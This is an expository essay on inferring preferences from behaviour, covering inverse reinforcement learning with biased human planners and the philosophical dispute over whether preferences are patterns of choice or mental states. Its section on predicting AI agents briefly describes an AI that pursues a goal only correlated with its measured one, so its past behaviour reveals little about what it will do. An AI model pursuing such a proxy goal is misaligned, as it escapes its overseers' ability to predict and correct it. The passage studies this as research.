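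Suppose Alice goes out for lunch and doesn't foresee such changes of mind. A vegetarian café is five minutes away, and she has to pass a doughnut shop after three minutes. Another branch of the same shop is two minutes away in the opposite direction. Let $C$ be the café's value to her and $D$ a doughnut's, with $k$ equal to 1 and delays in minutes. She sets out for the café but eats at the doughnut shop on the way instead. Her first decision implies that $C/6 > D/3$, and her second that $D > C/3$, so the café is worth between two and three times as much to her as a doughnut. An observer who allowed only for random mistakes would probably conclude that she likes doughnuts best, since that is what she ate.

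Evans and colleagues gave their program data on three lunches, of which the walker ate two at a doughnut shop and one at a café. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, whereas a version that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same data, 54 per cent judged that she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. Other participants explained a single walk. When they knew that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the café before, they rated temptation as the best explanation. When they knew neither, they more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference, and the program also gave these explanations more weight.

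The walker was an invented figure on a map, so nobody could check what she really wanted. The experiments tested whether the program's assumptions about people match the ones people make about one another. Those assumptions are in its list of planners, which ranges from choosing at random to choosing perfectly and leaves out anyone who works against her own goals. If a real person had a bias that wasn't on the list, the program could only attribute her behaviour to a bias that was.

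### Learning the planner from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn biases without starting from a list of them. They trained a neural network to plan the way a simulated agent did, then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave like the agent. The agents moved around small maps on which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged risks or gave in to temptation. Each type also had a version that made random errors.

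To get around the theorem, the researchers assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar maps, and then added one of two further assumptions. In one method, they gave the network the rewards on 7,000 maps. The network learned the agent's planner from those maps and used it to infer the rewards on 1,000 more. In the other method, they gave the network no rewards but assumed that the agent was nearly rational. The network started as a copy of a perfect planner, and training then adjusted the planner and the estimated rewards together.

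To score each method, Shah and colleagues let a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards, and measured how much of the highest possible true reward it collected. They also tested networks that simply assumed the agent was perfect, or noisy but otherwise rational:

| Agent | Assumed perfect | Assumed noisy | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned from a near-rational start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
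| Perfect | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% |
| Noisy, no other bias | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| Noisy and unaware of future temptation | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Average of all twelve types | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But neural networks plan only approximately, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this hurt performance more than learning the planner helped. Their figures support this for agents that made no random errors. On these agents, a learner that assumed perfect planning and used exact calculations instead of a network scored between 88 and 99 per cent. It beat both learned planners on every type, including the biased ones. On agents that made random errors, it usually did much worse than the learned planners.

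One version adjusted the planner and rewards together without starting near rationality. The rewards it inferred from a perfect agent were almost useless, recovering only 3 per cent of the maximum. But it predicted that agent's moves better than any other method when the walls of the map moved, getting 72 per cent right. The exact method recovered 98 per cent of the reward from the same agent but predicted only 26 per cent of its moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. A researcher who chose between these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have picked the one with almost useless rewards.

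Both successful methods make assumptions that are easier to satisfy in a simulation than with people. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks, because people probably have special rules of thumb for particular tasks. Assuming that the rewards on some tasks are known requires already knowing what people want in those tasks. The researchers recommended a middle ground between learning flexibly and relying on known human biases. Later work has mostly sought one by fixing the general form of the planner and estimating the rest.

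### What a wrong model of the person costs

Researchers most often estimate a person's rationality level, $\beta$. If the chance of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is its utility, then $\beta = 0$ means random choice and a high $\beta$ means nearly perfect choice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) found in simulations and a user study that overestimating $\beta$ can make the inferred rewards much less accurate. Estimating $\beta$ from data helped even when people had systematic biases that the model left out. The paper recommends estimating $\beta$ separately for each type of feedback, since showing a robot how to do a task may be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better.

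An example shows why overestimating $\beta$ is dangerous. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee by one unit and has a $\beta$ of 1, so she picks tea 73 per cent of the time. In three choices, she has an 18 per cent chance of picking coffee more often than tea. Suppose she picks coffee twice and tea once, and the learner initially thought she was equally likely to prefer either drink by one unit. A learner who knows her $\beta$ now puts the odds that she prefers coffee at 2.7 to 1, and might sensibly ask her. A learner who assumes a $\beta$ of 10 puts them at about 22,000 to 1 and sees no reason to ask.

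Assuming the wrong kind of bias can be worse than misjudging the size of the right one. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline after many late nights. The obvious explanation is that she underestimated the work. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting may infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

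A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer if the learner models the bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who might fall into a hole while trying to reach rewards on the far side. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are, so the learner can't infer from her choice how she values them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so the learner can infer which one she prefers, but only if it knows that she is an optimist.

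People can also be wrong about the machine that is learning from them. Someone might praise a robot for going around a rug because she wrongly thinks it would get stuck there, and the robot might infer that she doesn't want it on the rug. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, point out that earlier methods implicitly assumed people understood how the robot's actions worked. The person's beliefs about another agent are again unknown, but here that agent is the one learning from her.

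### Betting on one's own choices

Economists have looked for mistakes in a different way, by offering bets. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, start with a coin that has just come up heads six times. A woman can bet on tails, with a 45 per cent chance of winning $1 if she is right, or on heads, with a 55 per cent chance. She bets on tails. If $p$ is the probability she gives to tails, then

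$$0.45\,p > 0.55\,(1-p)$$

so $p$ is above 0.55, although the coin is fair. She might instead enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads. Köszegi and Rabin think it far more plausible that she believes tails is "due", the mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

An economist who accepts that a woman wrongly expects streaks of coin tosses to end can use her mistake to help infer her preferences. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the reverse. Each time she attaches blueberries to the side she thinks more likely, so she must like them better. An economist who attributed her bets to a taste for betting on change could not tell from them which berry she prefers.

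The same idea works for beliefs about one's own future behaviour. Suppose a man will choose tonight between exercise and television. This morning he has to attach a dollar to one of them, which he gets only if he chooses that option:

| | If he exercises | If he watches television |
|---|---|---|
| He attached the dollar to exercise | Exercise and $1 | Television |
| He attached the dollar to television | Exercise | Television and $1 |

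Suppose a man attaches a one-dollar reward to exercise every morning but watches television every night, so he keeps giving up a dollar he could have had. This shows that he was wrong about what he would do, provided that the dollar is too small to change his behavior and that he prefers to have it attached to the option he ends up choosing. If he would also commit to exercising when given the chance in the morning, the natural explanation is that he wants to exercise and overestimates his self-control.

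The method fails if his evenings are less predictable. If he watches television three nights out of four, attaching the dollar to exercise may be a sensible way to give himself an incentive. Köszegi and Rabin admit they found no way to measure beliefs in such cases.

Even a clearly revealed mistake may not show what someone wants. In an example from Köszegi and Rabin, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics and would commit herself to this if she could, but she asks for them during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she hadn't appreciated how painful labour would be, but her earlier choice is better if she gave in to the pain against her own considered wishes. Both theories explain the mistake, but they imply opposite advice. Köszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour on which the theories differ, as economists do with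 any two theories.

Side bets therefore avoid the theorem by making a mild assumption, that people like being paid for what they were going to do anyway. Inferring a preference from a false belief also requires a theory of when people judge correctly. For food, Köszegi and Rabin assume that a hungry person knows what eating is worth to her when hungry, and that retirement savings are worth the same to her however hungry she is.

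### Watching someone who is still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a machine that recommends films to a viewer who is still trying different genres. The machine has data on what she watches but not on how much she enjoys it, and what it can infer about her tastes depends on how she learns them.

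The machine could assume only that she has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average enjoyment she misses per film by not choosing the best genre shrinks to zero. It can then treat whatever she watched last as worth 1 and everything else as worth 0. Its recommendations will follow her choices one film later and do about as well.

But the machine can't learn how she ranks the other genres. If she watches thrillers every night, she may like nothing else, or she may like all genres equally. She has no regret either way, and observing her for more nights won't help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that every method of inferring the full reward function has this problem with some no-regret learner.

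They got further by assuming that she chooses with a known rationality level $\beta$, and that her estimates of what she likes approach the truth fast enough. The machine can then convert frequencies into rewards:

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln p(a) - \text{average of } \ln p \text{ over all options}\right]$$

where $p(a)$ is how often she has chosen $a$ so far. If $\beta$ is 1 and she has watched thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 and westerns 10, their rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Her early experiments distort these numbers, but the average error shrinks to zero as she watches more. Her random choices are what make this possible, since she has to watch some westerns for the machine to learn how little she likes them.

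Both assumptions exclude lasting false beliefs. If Vera always waited on the motorway ramp because she underestimated how often other drivers make room, she would have regret forever. These methods work when experience corrects people's false beliefs, but it often doesn't correct their beliefs about other agents.

### Accepting a range of answers

A learner can also assume that each person's mistakes are limited without saying what the mistakes are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) cap how far each demonstrator's behaviour can fall short of the best. They keep every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their caps.

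Suppose packers in a warehouse can use method A or method B. The rewards of the two methods add up to 1, which fixes the scale, and $x$ is the reward of A. An experienced packer uses A 80 per cent of the time, and her cap is 0.1. If A is better, she loses $2x-1$ on the 20 per cent of occasions when she uses B. If B is better, she loses $1-2x$ on the other 80 per cent. So

$$0.2\,(2x-1) \le 0.1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\,(1-2x) \le 0.1$$

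which puts $x$ between 0.44 and 0.75. A novice who uses each method half the time, also with a cap of 0.1, puts it between 0.40 and 0.60. Together they narrow it to between 0.44 and 0.60. The novice's behaviour shows no preference at all, but it helps because she couldn't have stayed within her cap if the methods differed greatly.

Adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of possible reward functions. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues proved that if the demonstrators vary enough, the truly best policy is optimal or nearly optimal under every remaining reward function, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. They also constructed cases in which two standard methods keep a fixed error, while the error of their own method can be made as small as one likes. One of the standard methods picks the rewards that make the observed behaviour most likely, so it tends to assign high rewards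 to whatever people do often, including common mistakes.

The caps serve the same purpose as the list of biases used by Evans and colleagues. If $x$ is 0.7, the novice loses 0.2 on average, so her cap was too low and the final range excludes the true value. Someone has to supply the caps, which is hard without already knowing what is best for each person. If a packer's cap is 1, the largest possible loss, the learner can't rule anything out because any behavior fits the cap. However tight the caps are, the set of possible reward functions always includes a constant one, so the researchers needed further restrictions to choose a useful function.

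### How far ahead people look

A pedestrian who steps out in front of a distant car may not mind the risk, or may not have thought far enough ahead to see it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) modelled the second possibility in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They assumed that a person has the same reward function in every situation but looks further ahead in some than in others. Their model combines several policies with different planning horizons, weighted according to the situation.

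They fitted the model to data from 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, then tested it on traffic that wasn't in the fitting data. It predicted the next action correctly 65 per cent of the time for the pedestrians and 72 per cent for the drivers. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight was correct 55 and 63 per cent of the time. Plain imitation, which infers no rewards, was more accurate than both, at 69 and 79 per cent.

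Experiments by Shah and colleagues showed that better prediction isn't evidence of more accurate reward estimates. Here, the new planner predicted people's behavior better but hardly changed the estimated rewards. Its estimates had an average correlation with the standard method's of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Repeated runs of a single method agreed with each other only about as well, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for the pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for the drivers.

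If the inferred foresight is real, it should be related to other facts about the person. Kim, Jeong and colleagues found some signs of this. Among the pedestrians, more anxious people varied their foresight less, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task performance. More impulsive drivers adjusted their foresight more when a car was near. That result was stronger ($p = 0.003$ after the same adjustment), although the measure behind it was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model. They propose testing the model by putting people under time pressure, which should shorten their foresight. This would be a better test than checking for more accurate predictions, because time pressure changes the planner and presumably doesn't change the rewards.

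### Predicting an AI agent

Researchers now also apply these methods to AI systems. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a model of polite speech that psychologists had fitted to people. In this model, a speaker giving her opinion of, say, a cake that deserves one star out of five weighs being informative, being kind and appearing to be both, which is why people often settle for something like "not amazing". The researchers asked language models to choose among such phrases and worked out which weights would explain their choices. The weights moved as expected when the researchers told the language models to be kind or informative. In models the researchers trained themselves, most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The weights show what a human-like speaker would have to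 care about to make the same choices, so they describe the language model's own goals only if it chooses its words as the psychologists' model assumes.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an observer knows an AI's goal but not its model of the world, and ask what the AI will do in a new environment. The observer also knows that the AI pursues its goal perfectly and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was trained.

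In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Forty per cent of its patients have a certain blood pressure. Half of these do well with treatment A, and all of them do well with treatment B. Now the AI moves to a clinic where another drug gives every patient that blood pressure. It has never seen what the drug does to the other 60 per cent, so it could believe anything about them:

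| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients who already have this blood pressure and do well | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share who need the drug to reach it and might do well | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Total share the AI might expect to do well | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

The AI might believe B is up to 0.8 better than A, or up to 0.4 worse. Both beliefs fit everything it did in training, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose. If 90 per cent of patients had already had this blood pressure, the ranges would have been 0.45 to 0.55 for A and 0.9 to 1.0 for B, so the observer could have been sure the AI wouldn't choose A.

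Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in this way. Watching the AI in more environments narrows the range. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. An observer also cannot learn from behaviour whether the AI considers its own decisions fair, in the sense that a patient from another group would have fared equally well.

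These bounds only narrow the possibilities, and they still depend on knowing the AI's goal. An AI might have learned to pursue something that is only correlated with the measured health of its patients. Bellot and colleagues considered an AI whose own standard is satisfied at least 90 per cent of the time when the measured one is. Their lower bound on B's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two standards are related, the bound falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the AI's past behaviour gives no information about what it will do next.

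## Do these results show that preferences are more than patterns of choice?

The results show that an observer often can't work out people's preferences from their choices, but not that preferences are more than patterns of choice. Behaviourists about preference hold that a preference is just a pattern in what someone chooses or would choose, while mentalists hold that it is a state of mind that helps cause the choice.

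The phrase "revealed preference" hides this disagreement. *Private and Public Preferences* gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. His choice reveals that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism, but it doesn't reveal that he wants a new government, because he may only think it dangerous to stay out of it.

### Hausman's argument from belief

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that economists should give up the notion. He made the case in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) and returned to it in *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), a chapter of a book on preferences. His argument runs roughly as follows:

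1. What people choose depends on what they believe as well as on what they prefer.
2. Given suitable beliefs, the same choice can therefore come from quite different preferences.
3. If preferences were nothing but choices, anyone who knew all of a person's choices would know her preferences.
4. Choices alone don't settle her preferences, so preferences aren't choices.
5. Economists can't escape by giving the word a technical meaning, because they explain choices by combining preferences with beliefs, and only preferences in the ordinary sense combine with beliefs to produce a choice.

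A behaviourist may object that the first step already uses "prefer" in the ordinary sense, which is the point in dispute. The fifth step is the reply to this objection. Beck notes that many economic models have separate functions for utility and belief. If the utility function were only a record of choices, it would already contain all the model's information about choices.

Hausman accepts that someone who knows a person's beliefs can usually infer her preferences from her choices. But Berneman's *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* quotes him as adding that this "does not support the claim that choice defines preference". Choices can be evidence of a preference without being the preference itself.

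Berneman thinks even this concession goes too far. An investor may want the highest return, believe that soybeans will bring it, and still buy a mutual fund because she made a mistake or panicked. An observer who knew her beliefs would wrongly conclude that she prefers low returns. This is another case of the unknown planner problem, which makes inference harder but doesn't support the behaviourist's view.

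### Why a game's choices can't define its payoffs

Hausman thinks that games show the mistake most vividly. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, develops the point with an example of Hausman's, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth:

| | Darcy's payoff | Elizabeth's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't propose | 2 | 2 |
| He proposes and she accepts | 3 | 1 |
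| He proposes and she refuses | 1 | 3 |

Darcy expects a refusal, so he says nothing. If his choice defined his payoffs, he would seem to prefer silence to marriage, although he wants marriage most. Elizabeth never gets to answer, so nothing she does shows what she wants either.

More observations of the same game wouldn't help, because only Elizabeth can choose between accepting Darcy and refusing him. If Darcy could dictate her answer, the outcome would no longer be her accepting him. Similarly, *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices can reveal.

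The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Lehtinen is criticising, reads payoffs as records of choices in simpler situations. His main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Adam and Eve each play "dove" or "hawk". These are Adam's payoffs:

| | Eve plays dove | Eve plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays dove | 3 | 1 |
| Adam plays hawk | 4 | 2 |

Binmore starts by asking what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had played dove. Adam would play hawk, so Binmore writes a larger number for hawk in the column for Eve playing dove. He then does the same for the other column. Binmore considers it nonsense to say that Adam plays hawk because hawk has the higher payoff, since the payoff is higher only because Adam would choose hawk.

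This reading has a sensible purpose. Binmore wants theorists to include everything that motivates the players, including sympathy, in the payoffs before they analyse the game. Nobody can then object that Adam might cooperate out of kindness, because any kindness would already be included in his payoffs. Lehtinen agrees with the rule but doesn't think it requires defining payoffs by choices.

Lehtinen also accepts that payoffs can describe what players would choose in hypothetical situations. But those situations differ from the game, in which Adam doesn't know what Eve will do. If hypothetical choices are allowed, we can equally ask whether Adam would prefer that both play dove or that both play hawk, and he would choose dove. This comparison makes the game a dilemma, but the answers to Binmore's two questions don't settle it.

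Adam's answers to those questions settle what he should do, because hawk is better for him in both cases. Whether Darcy should propose depends on what he expects Elizabeth to say, as well as his payoffs. Binmore doesn't take a strict revealed-preference approach to games that players solve by reasoning back from the last move. He points out that any behaviour in such games would fit the theory if theorists could fill in the payoffs afterwards.

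Hypothetical choices can't be observed, so a behaviourist who relies on them also gives up much of the appeal of revealed preference, which was that it used only what economists can observe.

### The case for behaviourism

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) is the boldest defence of treating preferences as patterns of choice. According to Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, it claims that economists should test theories only against evidence about choices, that two theories implying the same choices count as the same theory in economics, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function. Gul and Pesendorfer can accept that people have minds while holding that economics doesn't need to describe them.

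*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) is a more cautious defence. The philosopher Johanna Thoma concedes that economists must take account of a person's beliefs, but only when describing that person's options. Sam ate wasabi thinking it was avocado cream, so the option Sam chose should be described as something Sam took to be avocado cream. With the options described this way, a preference can still be a choice between them.

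Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a reason to treat preferences as patterns of choice. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from duty or after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how they do it. A theory of consistent choice covers all these cases, and researchers have also applied it to rats and pigeons.

Thoma also doubts that people have mental states as detailed as the preferences in economic models. Suppose she usually drinks coffee, but has tea before an important meeting to stay calm. To make her choices consistent, a model has to rank "coffee on a day without a meeting", "tea on a day with a meeting" and many other combinations. But she likes the taste of coffee and sometimes wants to stay calm. Thoma thinks these simpler attitudes explain her choices, and that the detailed ranking is best read as a summary of what she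 would choose.

On another view, preferences are part of an interpretation of a person's behaviour as a whole. Lehtinen quotes a version of this view from the philosopher Don Ross, who says that observers attribute beliefs and desires to players by taking the "intentional stance", Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. On this view, an interpreter attributes beliefs and desires together, looking for the combination that makes the most sense of everything the person does, so no single choice reveals a preference.

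### The case for mental states

Dietrich and List reply that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist could use only choices as evidence and still be studying states of mind. New kinds of evidence can also become available, as they did when physicists found ways to detect particles that had been purely theoretical.

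Dietrich and List's positive argument is that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require. Physicists believe in electrons for this reason. The best theories of economic decisions contain functions that play the part of preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept that these correspond to something real. Dietrich and List also think that if something motivates action, as preferences do, that is a good sign that it is a mental state.

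The argument supports the existence of preferences in general, but an economist can't use it to work out which preferences a particular person has. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when there is a larger one, and the small apple when only the medium and small ones are left. She may be following a rule of politeness or she may want her hosts' approval, and her choices fit both accounts. Dietrich and List think there can still be a fact about which account is correct, and that economists might discover it by asking her or watching her in other situations.

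Beck also objects that if preferring tea just means choosing tea, then saying someone chose tea because she prefers it explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can show how one choice fits into a larger pattern without naming a cause. But economists often want to know the causes of choices. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea, and would therefore also choose a 50 per cent chance of coffee over the same chance of tea. If someone pushes her hand towards the tea, her first choice changes, but she will presumably still pick the gamble on coffee. Beck concludes that something in her produces both choices.

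Beck also argues that Thoma's compromise still treats preferences as more than patterns of choice. Thoma includes a feature in the description of an option if believing it was present would change a person's choice. The natural explanation for the change is that she cares about the feature. An economist who describes options in Thoma's way therefore needs the same information about motives as one who describes them by what people care about.

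This objection is strong against the claim that behaviourists can do without motives, but weaker against Thoma's point about generality. Beck answers that point with functionalism, which identifies a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. Like a behaviourist, a functionalist can attribute preferences without knowing how someone's mind works. The two views then differ mainly over whether "preference" refers to the choices or to whatever produces them.

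### People who behave alike

Beck takes a test case from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vince both give nothing towards the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to happen but thinks that nobody else will give. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did. Can supporters of each view say that Tony and Vince want different things?

The answer depends on whether they have merely behaved alike so far, or would behave alike in every possible situation:

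| What a preference is | Alike so far | Alike in every possible situation |
|---|---|---|
| A choice someone has made | They want the same | They want the same |
| A choice someone would make (Binmore, Thoma) | They may differ | They want the same |
| Part of the best interpretation of all someone's behaviour | They may differ | They want the same, if the best interpretation is unique |
| A state that causes choices (Hausman, Dietrich and List, Beck) | They may differ | They may differ |

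Only the first view fails to distinguish Tony from Vince. A behaviourist who allows hypothetical choices can say that Tony would give if he expected his neighbours to, and that Vince wouldn't. Beck replies that Tony's regret about the fair is already evidence of this difference, and that behaviourists can't easily explain why it is. They could answer that people who express such regret tend to give when others do. That would justify the prediction about Tony, but it wouldn't explain why regret and giving are connected.

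Most of the results about games concern people whose choices have been the same so far. Dina goes in on 60 per cent of Fridays whether she wants company or wants the office to herself, but if she knew that Omar was coming, her choice would depend on which she wanted. Behaviourists of Thoma's kind can accept all these results as limits on what an observer can learn from a partial record.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about the second column, because their observer knows everything that a person would do. Ruth takes the stairs, and another woman might act as Ruth does in every situation while working against her own goals. A behaviourist can say that there is no real difference between the two cases. Someone who favours interpretation can say that both women want to be fit, because that account makes better sense of what they do. On this interpretive view, what Armstrong and Mindermann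 call a normative assumption is part of what it means to want something.

Mentalists can say that the two women want opposite things, but they need to explain what the difference consists in. Asking the women wouldn't help, since they would give the same answers. Examining their brains might help if different mechanisms produced the same behaviour, but an observer would still have to decide which part of the mechanism was the preference. Dietrich and List accept that some questions of this kind may have no answer. Most economists would say the same about whether one outcome has exactly twice the utility of another.

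### What follows for welfare

*Rationality preferences and utility theory* describes the aim of welfare economics as helping people move up their preference rankings. What counts as helping them therefore depends on what a preference is.

Gul and Pesendorfer judge an arrangement only by whether it is efficient given the preferences that people's choices reveal. It is efficient if no alternative would rank higher in one person's revealed preferences without ranking lower in someone else's. This standard keeps economists from substituting their own tastes for other people's. But it gives them no way to say that the woman in Köszegi and Rabin's example, who bets on tails because she thinks it is due, is losing money through a false belief.

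Thoma's version handles false beliefs better. It implies that Sam has not shown a liking for wasabi, so serving Sam more of it would not be a favour. If the neighbourhood is considering a compulsory levy for the fair, an economist can ask what Tony would choose if he knew that everyone was paying, and needn't treat his past refusal as opposition to the levy.

Policies often decide between outcomes that no individual could have chosen between. A law that made Adam and Eve both play dove would leave both better off, but neither can bring that about alone, and we can't infer from their play that they would welcome it. To say that they prefer this outcome, a behaviourist has to imagine a further choice, such as a vote on the law, whereas a mentalist can say that they already prefer it and treat the vote as one way of finding out.

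Mentalists have a harder task when they think people choose badly. Many behavioural economists try to "purify" preferences by working out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* notes that Hausman has endorsed this approach, but argues that it is psychologically and philosophically problematic. Purification also needs a standard for what counts as a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this standard can't be inferred from behaviour.

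A behaviourist can conclude that Ruth would benefit from a pill that kept her fit without climbing, because the behaviourist's definition of preference rules out her always acting against her own wishes. A mentalist needs an assumption about how people work to rule this out.
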